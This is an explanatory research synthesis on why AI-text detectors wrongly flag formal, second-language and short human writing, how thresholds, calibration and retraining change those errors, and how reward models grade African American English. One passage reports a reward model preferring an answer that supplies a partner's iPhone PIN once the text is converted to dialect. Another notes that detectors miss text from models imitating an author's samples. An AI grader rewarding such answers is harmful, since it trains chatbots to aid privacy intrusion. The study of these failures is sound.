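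Each part is a sum over genres. The first part measures unequal treatment within genres. It is 0.5 × 1 point for lab reports and zero for essays, for a total of 0.5 points. The second part measures the difference in the mix of work. It is 4.5% × 0.6 for lab reports minus 1% × 0.6 for essays, or 2.1 points. The mix therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gap.

A student who writes mostly lab reports faces a higher risk of error whatever causes the gap between two groups of writers, but the remedy depends on the cause. If one group's error rate is higher partly because it writes more lab reports, lowering the error rate on lab reports to the rate on essays would remove that part of the gap. Removing the rest would require the detector to treat the two groups' lab reports alike. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that some published gaps between groups could reflect the conditions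 in which each group usually writes. The gap between TOEFL candidates and eighth-graders may be an example.

Differences in the mix of texts sometimes explain little of the gap between groups. Visokay and colleagues made a related adjustment when comparing the prevalence of AI text on well-connected and obscure websites, giving each tier of sites the same mix of languages, page lengths and site types. This changed no tier's estimate by more than 1.2 percentage points, while prevalence ranged from about 12% to 28% across tiers.

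A different mix of genres can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 8% of one group's lab reports and 2% of its essays, twice the rates of 4% and 1% for everyone else. If lab reports make up one-sixth of that group's work and two-thirds of everyone else's, both groups have an overall false-positive rate of 3%.

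## Why do detectors misread some human writing?

Both people and machines can write predictable text. Detectors that measure only predictability don't account for how people write, so they tend to flag writers whose prose is conventional.

### What an ideal detector would compute

Schnell imagines two lotteries over all possible essays, one for people and one for machines. An ideal detector would know how likely each lottery is to produce a given essay, and would divide one probability by the other:

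likelihood ratio = P(text | machine) ÷ P(text | human)

A ratio above 1 is evidence of a machine author, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of a human one. Suppose that at some point in a lab report, a language model would write "The results are shown in Table 1" once in 100 tries, and so would a chemistry student. The ratio is 1, so the sentence isn't evidence either way. A more ornate sentence might come from the model once in 100,000 tries and from the student once in 10 million, giving a ratio of 100, which is strong evidence of a machine. A detector that used only the model's probability would wrongly rate the stock sentence as more machine-like than the ornate one, because the model is 1,000 times as likely to write it.

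Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built a simple version of this ratio from word counts. They had 23 language models rewrite abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. For each word, they estimated how often it appears in sentences from the rewritten and the human abstracts. To score a sentence, they combined the ratios for the words it contains and the words it lacks. When they trained this detector on a model's own rewrites and set it to flag 1% of human abstracts, it caught a median of 92.9% of the rewrites. Scientific abstracts are formal and conventional, but the detector had word counts from human abstracts as well as rewritten ones.

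In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Alexander Smirnov calculated the chance that a random formal text by a human would score as more machine-like than a random informal one. The chance would be 0.5 for a detector with no bias toward either style. It was 0.675, 0.870 and 0.907 for three scores based on predictability alone. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare a text's predictability with a baseline, did not penalise formal prose, with results of 0.454 and 0.328.

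However, that baseline comes from language models' predictions and contains no sample of human writing. Smirnov also estimated the missing probability more directly, using a copy of GPT-2 further trained on human text. The AUROC for separating machine text from formal student essays rose from 0.805 to 0.907.

Results from Park and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Four scores based on predictability flagged nearly every manuscript. Several scores with a built-in comparison flagged under 1%, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged about a quarter. The researchers used the same cutoff of 0.5 for all the scores, which may explain some of these differences.

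The human half of the ratio also depends on whose writing the detector uses for comparison. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce different kinds of text. The ETS detectors had the right comparison because they were trained on answers to the same questions.

### The typicality axis

Smirnov argues that trained classifiers mostly fail to avoid the problem, even though they learn from human examples. A neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. Smirnov took ELECTRA, a general-purpose network not yet trained to detect machine text. He averaged the lists for a set of human texts and for a set of machine texts, then drew a line from the human average to the machine average.

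Smirnov calls this line the typicality axis because texts further toward the machine end tend to be more predictable. The name would be questionable if it rested only on the difference between machine and human texts, so he drew a second line using only human texts, ordered by predictability. It pointed in a similar direction (a cosine of 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated).

Next, he split a trained detector's signal into an inherited part, which lies along the axis and existed before training, and a residual, which training added. He tested each part on text from language models missing from the training data. The inherited part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, while the residual had 0.55 to 0.60, little better than guessing. The detector's ability to recognize text from new models therefore came mostly from the inherited part, which also made formal human prose look machine-made.

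The detector relied on typicality mainly when the text was unfamiliar. When Smirnov compared human and machine texts of matching typicality, the AUROC on text from unseen models fell from 0.85 to 0.58, but it stayed at 0.99 on news articles from a source used in training. The detector had learned other differences between human and machine text, but they did not carry over to new models.

### Changing typicality without changing the author

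Two experiments changed how typical a text was without changing its author. The first used temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less likely words. As Smirnov raised the temperature, the detector's average score for the machine text fell from 0.92 to 0.07. Of 100 machine texts that the detector had caught, 86 passed as human at a higher temperature. By comparison, the median formal human essay scored 0.995.

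The detector clearly responds to typicality, but its failure to catch high-temperature text does not by itself prove that it lacks the human half of the ratio. Such text is unusual for a machine too, so a detector trained only on text generated at ordinary settings could miss it even if it computed the ratio correctly.

In the second experiment, researchers made small grammar corrections to essays by second-language writers without changing the content. The detector's score rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as for writing by fluent native speakers. Edits to already polished *New York Times* articles had almost no effect, so editing alone did not cause the increase.

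In Park and colleagues' much larger study, heavier editing raised the scores of detectors based on predictability, as Smirnov's account implies. But it lowered the scores of MAGE and RADAR, which are trained classifiers like the ones Smirnov studied. A third classifier, RoBERTa, gave slightly lower scores after edits that the researchers classed as grammatical and higher scores after changes to sentence structure. The two experiments differ, since professional editors do more than correct grammar, but trained classifiers do not always score more polished English as more machine-like.

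### Why formal native prose can fare worst

Smirnov's most surprising result is that formal prose by native speakers had the highest false-positive rates in his tests, since most discussion of bias in detectors is about second-language writers. The table gives rates for an ELECTRA detector at two thresholds. The columns may come from different training runs, so the ranking within each column matters more than the exact differences between columns.

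| Human writing | Default threshold | Threshold that catches 90% of familiar machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Formal student essays by native speakers | 70% | 8.0% |
| Scientific papers | 65% | 7.1% |
| *New York Times* articles | 33.5% | 0.8% |
| Hinglish | 46.5% | about 0.1% |

Error rates for learners' essays and African American English were as low as those for Hinglish at the second threshold, so Smirnov concludes that detectors penalise formal prose rather than non-standard English as such.

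This conclusion holds only at some thresholds. At the default one, the detector flagged Hinglish text more often than text from the *New York Times*. The second threshold is also lenient, because familiar machine text is easy to catch. Catching 90% of text from unseen models required a much lower threshold, and the detector then flagged 69% of formal human writing. At a threshold chosen in the same way, classifiers that Smirnov had trained to be fairer flagged 46% of learners' essays when built on ELECTRA, and at most 13% when built on two other networks. Learners' essays were still flagged less often than formal writing by native writers.

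Much of the research on second-language writers is consistent with this explanation. The 2023 TOEFL study compared its test-takers with American eighth-graders, whose prose is probably less formal than that of the native speakers in Smirnov's tests. In the ICNALE essays, where learners and native speakers answered the same questions, most detectors did worst on the native speakers' writing.

Second-language writing may also have opposing effects on a detector's score, because a narrow vocabulary makes text more predictable and grammatical errors make it less predictable. That would explain why ChatGPT's richer word choices made the TOEFL essays look more human, and why Smirnov's grammar corrections made learners' essays look more machine-like. Which effect is stronger would depend on the writer and the detector. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it does not fully explain the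 results of the study of US school essays, where most detectors flagged English-language learners somewhat more often than their classmates even after the researchers adjusted for perplexity.

### The trade-off across 56 detectors

If typicality works on new models but also penalises formal writers, it should be hard to build a detector that is both accurate on new models and fair to formal writers. Smirnov plotted 56 publicly available detectors by their AUROC on text from unseen models and by a fairness score, which is higher when a detector flags formal human writing less often. The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.85, and no detector did well on both.

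The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plot leaves out 20 detectors that did badly on both measures. Even if the two measures were unrelated and spread evenly, dropping every detector in the bottom half of both would produce a rank correlation of about −0.33. The lack of any detector that did well on both measures is better evidence, but it depends on the cutoff. Fakespot had an AUROC of 0.995 and a fairness score of 0.4955, just below the cutoff of 0.5.

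A separate test compared eight detectors, with thresholds set to flag 5% of informal human texts. The four strongest detectors flagged 71% to 98% of formal student essays, while the other four flagged 2% to 12%.

Smirnov also proves a limit on recalibration, or adjusting a detector's scores or threshold in the same way for everyone. The proof assumes that a detector's score for human text depends only on the text's typicality. Under that assumption, recalibration can change where flagging begins but not how human texts rank. A school's choice of what share of machine text to catch therefore fixes both the threshold and each group's false-positive rate. In the earlier college example, a shared threshold that gives everyone else a false-positive rate of 0.42% always gives the subgroup 12%. The proof does not cover separate thresholds for each group.

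The assumption does not hold for every detector. Smirnov trained one on the larger language model LLaMA-3-8B, and it flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold. Changing the threshold cut this to 16% while the detector still caught 90% of machine text.

Retraining did not solve the problem in Smirnov's experiments either. When he penalised an ELECTRA detector during training for relying on typicality, its AUROC on text from unseen models fell from 0.94 to 0.36, but stayed nearly perfect on familiar text. Adding labelled formal essays to the training data helped more and cut the false-positive rate on such essays from 68% to 42%. A more aggressive attempt lowered it to 14% but raised the rate for English learners to 80%.

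### Do the best commercial detectors have the same weakness?

Smirnov tested public models and one commercial product that he does not name, but not GPTZero, Turnitin or Pangram. The evidence on GPTZero and Pangram suggests that they rarely flag formal human prose. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 PNAS abstracts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of admissions essays from before ChatGPT and Pangram flagged at most 0.1%, counting only the "AI" label.

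These low rates could mean that the detectors miss more AI text, as Smirnov's trade-off implies. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no sign of this in a small test, in which both products cleared all 200 human texts and flagged all 200 texts by three recent models. But when Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram abstracts that language models had rewritten, the share it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a model Meta released in August 2026. Pangram has since retired the version they tested.

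Nakajima and Mizuno's own classifiers are a better test of the trade-off because the researchers controlled the training data. They trained each detector only on rewrites by one company's earlier models, then tested it on that company's next model. For 18 of the 20 new models, detectors set to flag 1% of human abstracts caught more than 85% of rewrites. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'.

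So a detector can often handle a new model without flagging much formal prose, but it can also fail suddenly. This does not refute Smirnov, who limits his claim to detectors facing both unfamiliar human writing and unfamiliar models, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors were trained on abstracts from the same journal. Commercial detectors have to judge assignments and writers they were not trained on, and few tests measure how well they do this when the language model is also new.

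Another result gives reason to doubt that Smirnov's explanation covers current models. The typicality axis of the untrained networks could not distinguish the text of 2025 commercial models from *New York Times* articles (AUROCs of 0.25 to 0.50), so detectors that catch such machine text must be using some other signal.

### Garland's three bounds

Smirnov's limits apply to detectors that depend on typicality. Garland derives limits for any detector that judges a single text on its words alone. Garland's limits are based on total variation distance, which measures how much two sources of text differ.

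Suppose only three essays, A, B and C, were possible. Students write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a machine writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A detector that flags only C catches 50% of machine essays and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. The gap is 30 percentage points, and no other choice of essays does better, so the distance is 0.3. In general, a detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the distance:

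detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ distance

The subgroup bound is the floor on a group's false-positive rate described earlier, which applies this inequality to the group's pooled writing.

The average bound covers the whole student body, but some students write much like a machine. In Garland's example, the writing of 10% of students is within a distance of 0.05 of machine text, and the detector catches 80% of machine essays. The detector must then have a false-positive rate of at least 75% for those students. Even if it never flags anyone else by mistake, its overall false-positive rate is at least 10% of 75%, or 7.5%. At a university that tests one honest essay from each of 10,000 students, this means about 750 false flags.

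The worst-case bound applies when a detector must keep every student's false-positive rate at or below some limit, such as 1%. If the student whose writing is closest to the machine's is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine text, however different the other students' writing is.

### How close is human writing to machine writing?

Garland's mathematics is sound, but the bounds matter only if some people's writing is close to machine text. Garland calls the 10% and 0.05 illustrative and says that nobody has measured either, but also argues that they are plausible. One of Garland's arguments is that detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays. That rate doesn't show the essays were close to machine text, because a bad detector can flag human text that is nothing like a machine's. A detector that flagged every essay would have a false-positive rate of 100%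 however far the essays were from machine text.

The other argument starts from earlier estimates that human and machine passages of about 300 tokens were 0.2 to 0.4 apart. Garland treats this pooled distance as an upper limit on the distance between a machine's writing and that of the individual students who write most like it. But Garland also states in the appendix that a pooled distance is never larger than the average individual distance. Each student might have favourite phrases that set their writing apart from the machine's, while the class as a whole uses the same range of phrases as the machine. The pooled distance would then be small even though no individual student's writing was close to the machine's.

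The inequality also implies that the distance is at least the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so if a detector does well on a group, that group's writing must be far from machine text. Nakajima and Mizuno's best classifiers, trained on the model they were testing, detected a median of 99.9% of rewritten abstracts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The distance is therefore about 0.99 or more for a typical model, even though the abstracts are formal and the machine versions have the same content. By the average bound, at most about 1% of the authors could be within 0.05 of such a model.

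The same calculation applies to second-language writers. On short answers from an English proficiency test, the ETS classifier missed 84 of 1,000 GPT-4 essays and wrongly flagged 4 of 1,000 human ones. These error rates imply a distance of about 0.91 or more, and mean that fewer than 1% of the test-takers could have been within 0.05, while Garland's example would require 10%.

A detector can do badly even when human and AI text differ enough to tell apart. Pangram caught only about 20% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, but a classifier trained on that model's output caught 97.4%, so the rewrites were detectable. Four public detectors, including Binoculars and RADAR, had median AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.67 on the same abstracts and rewrites. Their errors came from how they scored the texts, and a better detector could avoid most of them.

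These results cover only two kinds of writing. Garland expects more overlap on tightly constrained tasks, such as summarising an article in 500 words. Nobody has measured the distance for most school assignments. Very short answers also give a detector less evidence. Schnell notes that more text can never make the best possible detector worse, though it may not make it much better.

Even if a detector has a low average false-positive rate for a group, it may repeatedly flag one member whose writing closely resembles machine-generated text. A school could identify that student only by running the detector on many essays it knew the student had written.

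## Can thresholds or retraining even out detector errors?

Giving each group of writers its own threshold can equalize their false-positive rates. But the group whose writing looks most machine-like then needs the strictest threshold for flagging text, which usually makes the detector miss more machine-written text. Retraining can reduce both false positives and misses because it changes the detector's scores.

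### Three ways to set a threshold

Suppose human texts have a mean score of 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Machine texts have a mean score of 3 whoever submits them, and all the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives group A a false-positive rate of 1% and group B a rate of about 9%, and it catches 75% of machine texts. Raising group B's threshold to 3.33 lowers its false-positive rate to 1%, but the detector then catches only 37% of the machine texts that group B submits.

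A school could also apply the stricter threshold to everyone. The last column of the table assumes that machines wrote 10% of group B's texts.

| Thresholds | False-positive rate, A / B | Detection rate, A / B | Share of flags in B that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for everyone | 1% / 9% | 75% / 75% | 47% |
| 2.33 for A, 3.33 for B | 1% / 1% | 75% / 37% | 81% |
| 3.33 for everyone | 0.04% / 1% | 37% / 37% | 81% |

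Separate thresholds protect honest writers in group B, but a student in group B who submits machine text is half as likely to be caught as one in group A. No pair of thresholds gives both groups a 1% false-positive rate and a 75% detection rate, because group B's human scores overlap more with the machine scores.

Separate thresholds can equalize both false-positive and detection rates when a subgroup's human and machine scores shift by the same amount. In the earlier college example, both were 1.46 points higher in the subgroup, so raising its threshold by 1.46 would give it the same 0.42% false-positive rate and 90% detection rate as everyone else. Text length can shift both because it affects the scores of human and machine texts alike. A writer's background is less likely to, because a second-language writer who pastes in ChatGPT's answer submits much the same text as anyone else would.

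### FairOPT

*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues, 2025) presents FairOPT, an algorithm that learns a separate threshold for each subgroup of texts. FairOPT needs a detector's score for each text, the text's true origin and its subgroup. Without changing the detector, it adjusts the thresholds to shrink the differences in error rates between subgroups while keeping overall performance close to where it started. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang) had earlier done this for demographic groups in other kinds of classification.

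FairOPT divides texts into subgroups by length (short, medium or long), formality, sentiment (positive or negative), and which of five personality traits, such as neuroticism, the style suggests. None of the 60 resulting subgroups is demographic, so FairOPT has not been shown to even out errors between, for example, second-language writers and native speakers.

Across nine detectors and three benchmarks, FairOPT reduced the disparity in false-positive rates from 0.947, at the usual threshold of 0.5, to 0.431. If disparity means the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup rates, a gap of 43 percentage points remained, so some subgroups still had very high false-positive rates. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 63.4%, a much larger drop than the 0.005% reported in the paper's abstract. The benefit varied by detector. A combined measure of disparity fell by 85% for one version of E5 and rose by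 about 2% for RADAR.

The subgroup thresholds that Jung and colleagues list run from about 0.94 to 0.998, all far above 0.5. Much of the improvement may therefore come from raising the threshold for everyone, which also shrank the percentage-point gap in the college example. The study compared FairOPT with shared thresholds of 0.5 and 0.287, but a shared threshold of about 0.97 would have better tested whether setting separate thresholds for subgroups helped.

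Even with a small loss of accuracy, the detector may also miss many more machine texts. Raising a threshold can only reduce false flags and increase misses, so if accuracy barely changes, the detector misses about one more machine text for every false flag it avoids.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold using texts known to be human-written. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to AI-text detection. Suppose a school has 999 essays from before ChatGPT and wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. It runs the detector on all of them and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. It then flags any new essay that scores above the threshold.

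This works because a new human essay from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking of all 1,000 essays. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, with *n* human texts and a target rate of α, the threshold is the score in this position, counting from the lowest and rounding up:

position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α)

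The argument doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or the detector to be accurate. A detector that assigned scores at random would also have a false-positive rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of machine texts.

The guarantee applies to the false-positive rate averaged over all writers from the source, so a subgroup's rate can be much higher. Suppose 90% of the human essays come from group A and 10% from group B. With enough essays, conformal calibration puts the threshold at about 2.59. Group A's false-positive rate is then 0.5% and group B's is 5.6%, which average out to the promised 1%. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, found a similar gap on real text. They calibrated a simple predictability score to flag 5% of 50-token human passages from three sources combined, and it flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of the news passages.

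The guarantee also fails if the new texts come from a different source than the calibration texts. Zhu and colleagues found higher false-positive rates when they calibrated Binoculars on a single kind of writing, such as news, and tested it on other datasets. Visokay and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark texts and got higher rates on real web pages. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Mandap and colleagues note that people outside the calibration population can also write unusual text, so a flag alone cannot establish that a machine wrote it.

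### Calibrating each group separately

Repeating the procedure with each group's texts extends the guarantee to each group, but the school must then know every writer's group, both when it sets the thresholds and when it uses them.

Setting a threshold for each group also requires enough human-written texts from that group. Mandap and colleagues show that a 1% false-positive target requires at least 99 texts and a 0.1% target at least 999. With exactly 99, the threshold is the single highest score, so one unusual essay can determine it. In a simulation by Janga and Zhan with a 1% target, thresholds based on 100 texts usually produced false-positive rates between 0.02% and 3.7%. With 2,000 texts, the range narrowed to between 0.6% and 1.4%. Even 1,000 texts for each of FairOPT's 60 subgroups would total 60,000.

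Calibrating a threshold for each group still controls only the average error rate within that group. A threshold calibrated on all second-language writers could be too lenient for fluent graduate students and too strict for beginners, or the reverse, depending on the detector.

### Thresholds by length

Length is an easier case because it is visible in the text. Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars and two simpler predictability scores on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, and on versions generated by two open models. They cut the passages to between 10 and 200 tokens and aimed for a 5% false-positive rate.

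A threshold set on 200-token passages gave Binoculars a false-positive rate of 29.4% at 10 tokens. Many detectors average a statistic over a text's tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more by chance, so more human passages end up above the threshold. If the mean human score stays the same at every length, the expected rate is:

false-positive rate at *n* tokens = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/200))

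Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% target. The formula gives 36% at 10 tokens, somewhat above the measured rate, because it overestimates the spread of scores on short texts. A bell curve fitted to the actual scores gives 29%.

The other two scores erred in the opposite direction. The average log-likelihood of human passages fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, probably because a language model has little context for predicting the start of a text. The same threshold therefore became too strict, and only 1.0% of 10-token human passages exceeded it.

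With a separate conformal threshold for each length, all three detectors had false-positive rates between 4.9% and 5.0% at every length, averaged over 300 random divisions of the documents. The rate in any one division could be off by about 1.7 points. The table gives the results for Binoculars.

| Tokens | False-positive rate, one threshold | False-positive rate, threshold for each length | Detection rate, threshold for each length |
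|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 4.9% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 5.0% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |

Calibration held the false-positive rate constant, but short passages still contained too little evidence for reliable detection. If machines had written 10% of the 10-token passages, fewer than one in five flagged passages would have been machine-written. The other two detectors did worse at every length. The researchers estimate that the log-likelihood score would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text.

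The length groups also had to be narrow. With one threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars had a false-positive rate of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

Setting separate thresholds by text length can also improve detection. Zhu and colleagues found that longer texts tended to get higher scores, so a single threshold strict enough for long human texts missed short machine texts. On the MAGE benchmark, length-specific thresholds raised Binoculars' detection rate from 24% to 73% with false positives capped at 0.5%. This resembles the college example, in which human and machine scores rise together.

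Janga and Zhan did not test writing by second-language writers, and they recommend calibrating and testing separately for such groups. Setting thresholds by text length would narrow a gap between two groups of writers only if one group writes shorter texts.

### Retraining on false positives

Retraining can greatly reduce the tradeoff between catching machine texts and falsely flagging human ones. If it raised the mean machine score in the two-group example from 3 to 6, the strict threshold of 3.33 would catch 99.6% of machine texts, and neither group's false-positive rate would exceed 1%.

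Emi and Spero report how adding wrongly flagged human texts and matching machine texts to Pangram's training data affected its false-positive rates on human texts kept out of training.

| Human texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Second-language writing | 1.44% | 0.01% |

These are the company's own figures from 2024, and the test texts resembled the training data. When the developers left email out of training, the false-positive rate on a large archive of company emails was 0.8%. After they added email, the detector made no errors on 1,000 test messages. Student writing matters most to schools, but the developers had too few examples to use this method on it. The report's results still show the false-positive rate on student writing falling from 0.75% to 0.04%, although its text describes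 performance there as unchanged.

The company also tested three collections of second-language essays. Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study, none of 3,907 essays by US school students learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates.

Independent tests support the low overall error rate. Pangram stayed accurate under a 0.5% cap on false positives in Jabarian and Imas's tests and flagged none of Epoch AI's human passages. The June 2026 version also caught all 297 of Epoch AI's machine passages written from a short prompt. But when the language models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones.

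Neither test compares second-language writers with native speakers, and the human writers in Epoch AI's test were well-known authors. The tests also can't isolate the effect of retraining, because Pangram differs from its competitors in more than its retraining. *Amplifying, Not Learning* found that recalibrating and retraining open detectors tended to move the harm to other writers.

### Declining to give a verdict

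A detector can also abstain when the evidence is too weak. Janga and Zhan estimate the detection rate at each length and withhold all verdicts at that length if the rate is clearly below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. The rule depends on a passage's length, not its score, so the false-positive rate stays on target among the passages that get a verdict.

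Some commercial detectors use a simpler threshold based on text length. Turnitin requires at least 300 words, and Chambers and Kelley note that the company reported a significant gap between second-language and native writers only on shorter texts. The Decoder reports that Originality.AI often refused to process very short texts in Jabarian and Imas's tests.

An intermediate label can serve the same purpose. According to Emi and Spero, a 2023 version of GPTZero flagged seven of the 91 TOEFL essays (7.7%), but only one if "possible AI content" did not count as a flag. The intermediate label protects students only if teachers do not treat it as any evidence of AI use.

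A detector can abstain more often for one group than for another. In the two-group example with separate thresholds, requiring a detection rate of at least 50% would mean giving no verdicts in group B. The detector would then never falsely accuse honest writers in that group, but their teachers would have to judge suspicious essays some other way, with errors that nobody has measured.

### Using a writer's group to set a threshold

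Setting a separate threshold for each group of writers requires knowing which group a writer belongs to. Jung, Lee and colleagues note in *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* that group membership is often unknown when a model is in use. Researchers may lack this information too. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) reports fewer false positives on academic writing, but its student essays had no demographic labels, so it could not compare groups.

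Asking writers which group they belong to gives them a reason to lie. In the two-group example, a student who submits machine text could cut the chance of being caught from 75% to 37% by claiming to belong to group B. Guessing the group from the text would misclassify fluent second-language writers. Even a correct label may not be enough to set the threshold. Park and colleagues found that professional editing raised second-language authors' scores on some detectors and lowered them on others, so the right threshold would also depend on the detector and on whether someone had edited the text.

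Using different thresholds for different groups also faces legal obstacles. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that screened applicants' writing samples with a different threshold for each national origin could violate it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include most schools and universities. Neither law lists first language, but it is closely tied to national origin. English-learner status may be easier to use, since US schools already record it and give these students extra support. In the European Union, data protection law restricts the processing of data on ethnic origin and health, which would make thresholds based on ethnicity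 or disability hard to justify. It is uncertain how any of these rules would apply to an AI-text detector.

Thresholds based on a text's features can be set without knowing who wrote it. While FairOPT uses fixed subgroups, *MoSEs* (2025) estimates a threshold for each text from its features. This approach may also address the cause of some gaps more directly, because writers from any group can use a formal register or a rigid template, as *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* points out. But such thresholds won't remove a gap between two groups whose texts have the same measured features and still get different scores.

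A school could also collect human essays from each group, find the threshold that keeps the worst-affected group's false-positive rate at 1%, and use it for everyone. It would need to know writers' backgrounds only for this calibration sample, and students could volunteer that information. Under this policy, the weak detector in the two-group example would miss 63% of machine texts, while the retrained one would miss 0.4%.

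## Do graders of model outputs do worse in some dialects and languages?

Graders are usually less accurate in languages with relatively little text online, such as Swahili and Yoruba, than in English. Reward models also seem slightly less accurate on African American English. It is less clear whether graders prefer English, or mainstream American English, when two answers are equally good, because the results depend on the grader and on how researchers produced the texts.

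### Two kinds of failure

A grader can be less accurate in one language or dialect than in another, or it can favor answers in one over answers in the other. Suppose a grader compares pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. If it picks the right answer in 90% of pairs written entirely in English and 75% of pairs written entirely in Swahili, it has an accuracy gap. Now suppose each pair has one answer in each language. If the grader picks the right answer 95% of the time when that answer is in English and 65% when it is in Swahili, it has a 30-point preference for English.

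A grader can be less accurate in one language without preferring another, and it can have a preference without an accuracy gap. For example, it may judge Swahili answers poorly but favour neither Swahili nor English, or judge both languages perfectly but still choose the English answer whenever two answers are equally good. An accuracy gap makes it harder for a developer to learn which model is better in Swahili. If a reward model has a preference, the next model trained with it learns to write in the favoured language or dialect.

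### Reward models on African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer. Human annotators chose the better answer in some pairs, and in others it is the one from a stronger model. They converted every prompt and answer into African American English using two sets of fixed rules. One set changes grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation.

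All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in the converted text. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, where guessing would score 50%. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models, and the largest was 7 percentage points. In one example, a user asks for the PIN to a partner's iPhone. A reward model preferred the refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave a PIN after the conversion.

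Some of this drop may come from the conversion rather than the dialect. The researchers had to assume that the better answer was still better after a program rewrote both. In earlier work, speakers of African American English who checked the conversion rules rated the spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) gives some reason to think dialect matters beyond the effect of odd spelling. In the study, language models answered reasoning questions rather than grading answers. Putting the questions in African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character changes and translations into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The study did not run this comparison on reward models, which might show the same pattern.

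### Converted and human-written dialect

Mire and colleagues also compared each reward model's scores for the two versions of each text. On the RewardBench answers, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. The effect sizes, which express the average difference relative to how much the differences vary, ranged from 0.44 to 1.03.

The pattern did not appear in 2,365 pairs written by people. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The largest effect in favour of African American English was 0.65, and the largest in favour of mainstream English was 0.34.

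This contrast suggests that reward models may have penalised the synthetic dialect because it was artificial. One converted answer contains "uploat" for "upload", which looks like a typo. The conversion rules also put dialect features into long, formal chatbot answers, where people rarely use them. A reward model that penalises apparent mistakes would give such text a low score regardless of how it scores real African American English.

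The two tests differ in other ways, though. Most of the human-written pairs are tweets, and the reward models scored them without a prompt, which is not how developers use them. In RewardBench, a program rewrote mainstream text into dialect, whereas paid workers rewrote the dialect tweets into mainstream text. If reward models favoured originals over rewrites, the two tests would give opposite results even if dialect had no effect. A better test would use prompts and answers that speakers of African American English had written in both dialects.

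Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers in the prompt's dialect. When the prompt had been converted to African American English, all 17 models still gave higher scores to the answer in mainstream English. Training on these scores would push a chatbot toward mainstream English whatever dialect its user writes in. Some users may want that. The researchers cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. So whether the models' preference is an error depends on whose ratings are the reference.

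### Changing only the question, and rating people's tweets

*The Dialect Tax* also tested ten reward models, keeping the correct answer to each reasoning problem fixed and changing only the dialect of the question. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher with questions in mainstream English for algorithm problems and with questions in African American English for logic and planning. No effect size for these tasks was above 0.25.

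Such differences may do little harm by themselves. Developers mostly use reward models to compare answers to the same question, so raising all the answers' scores equally would not change which one ranks highest.

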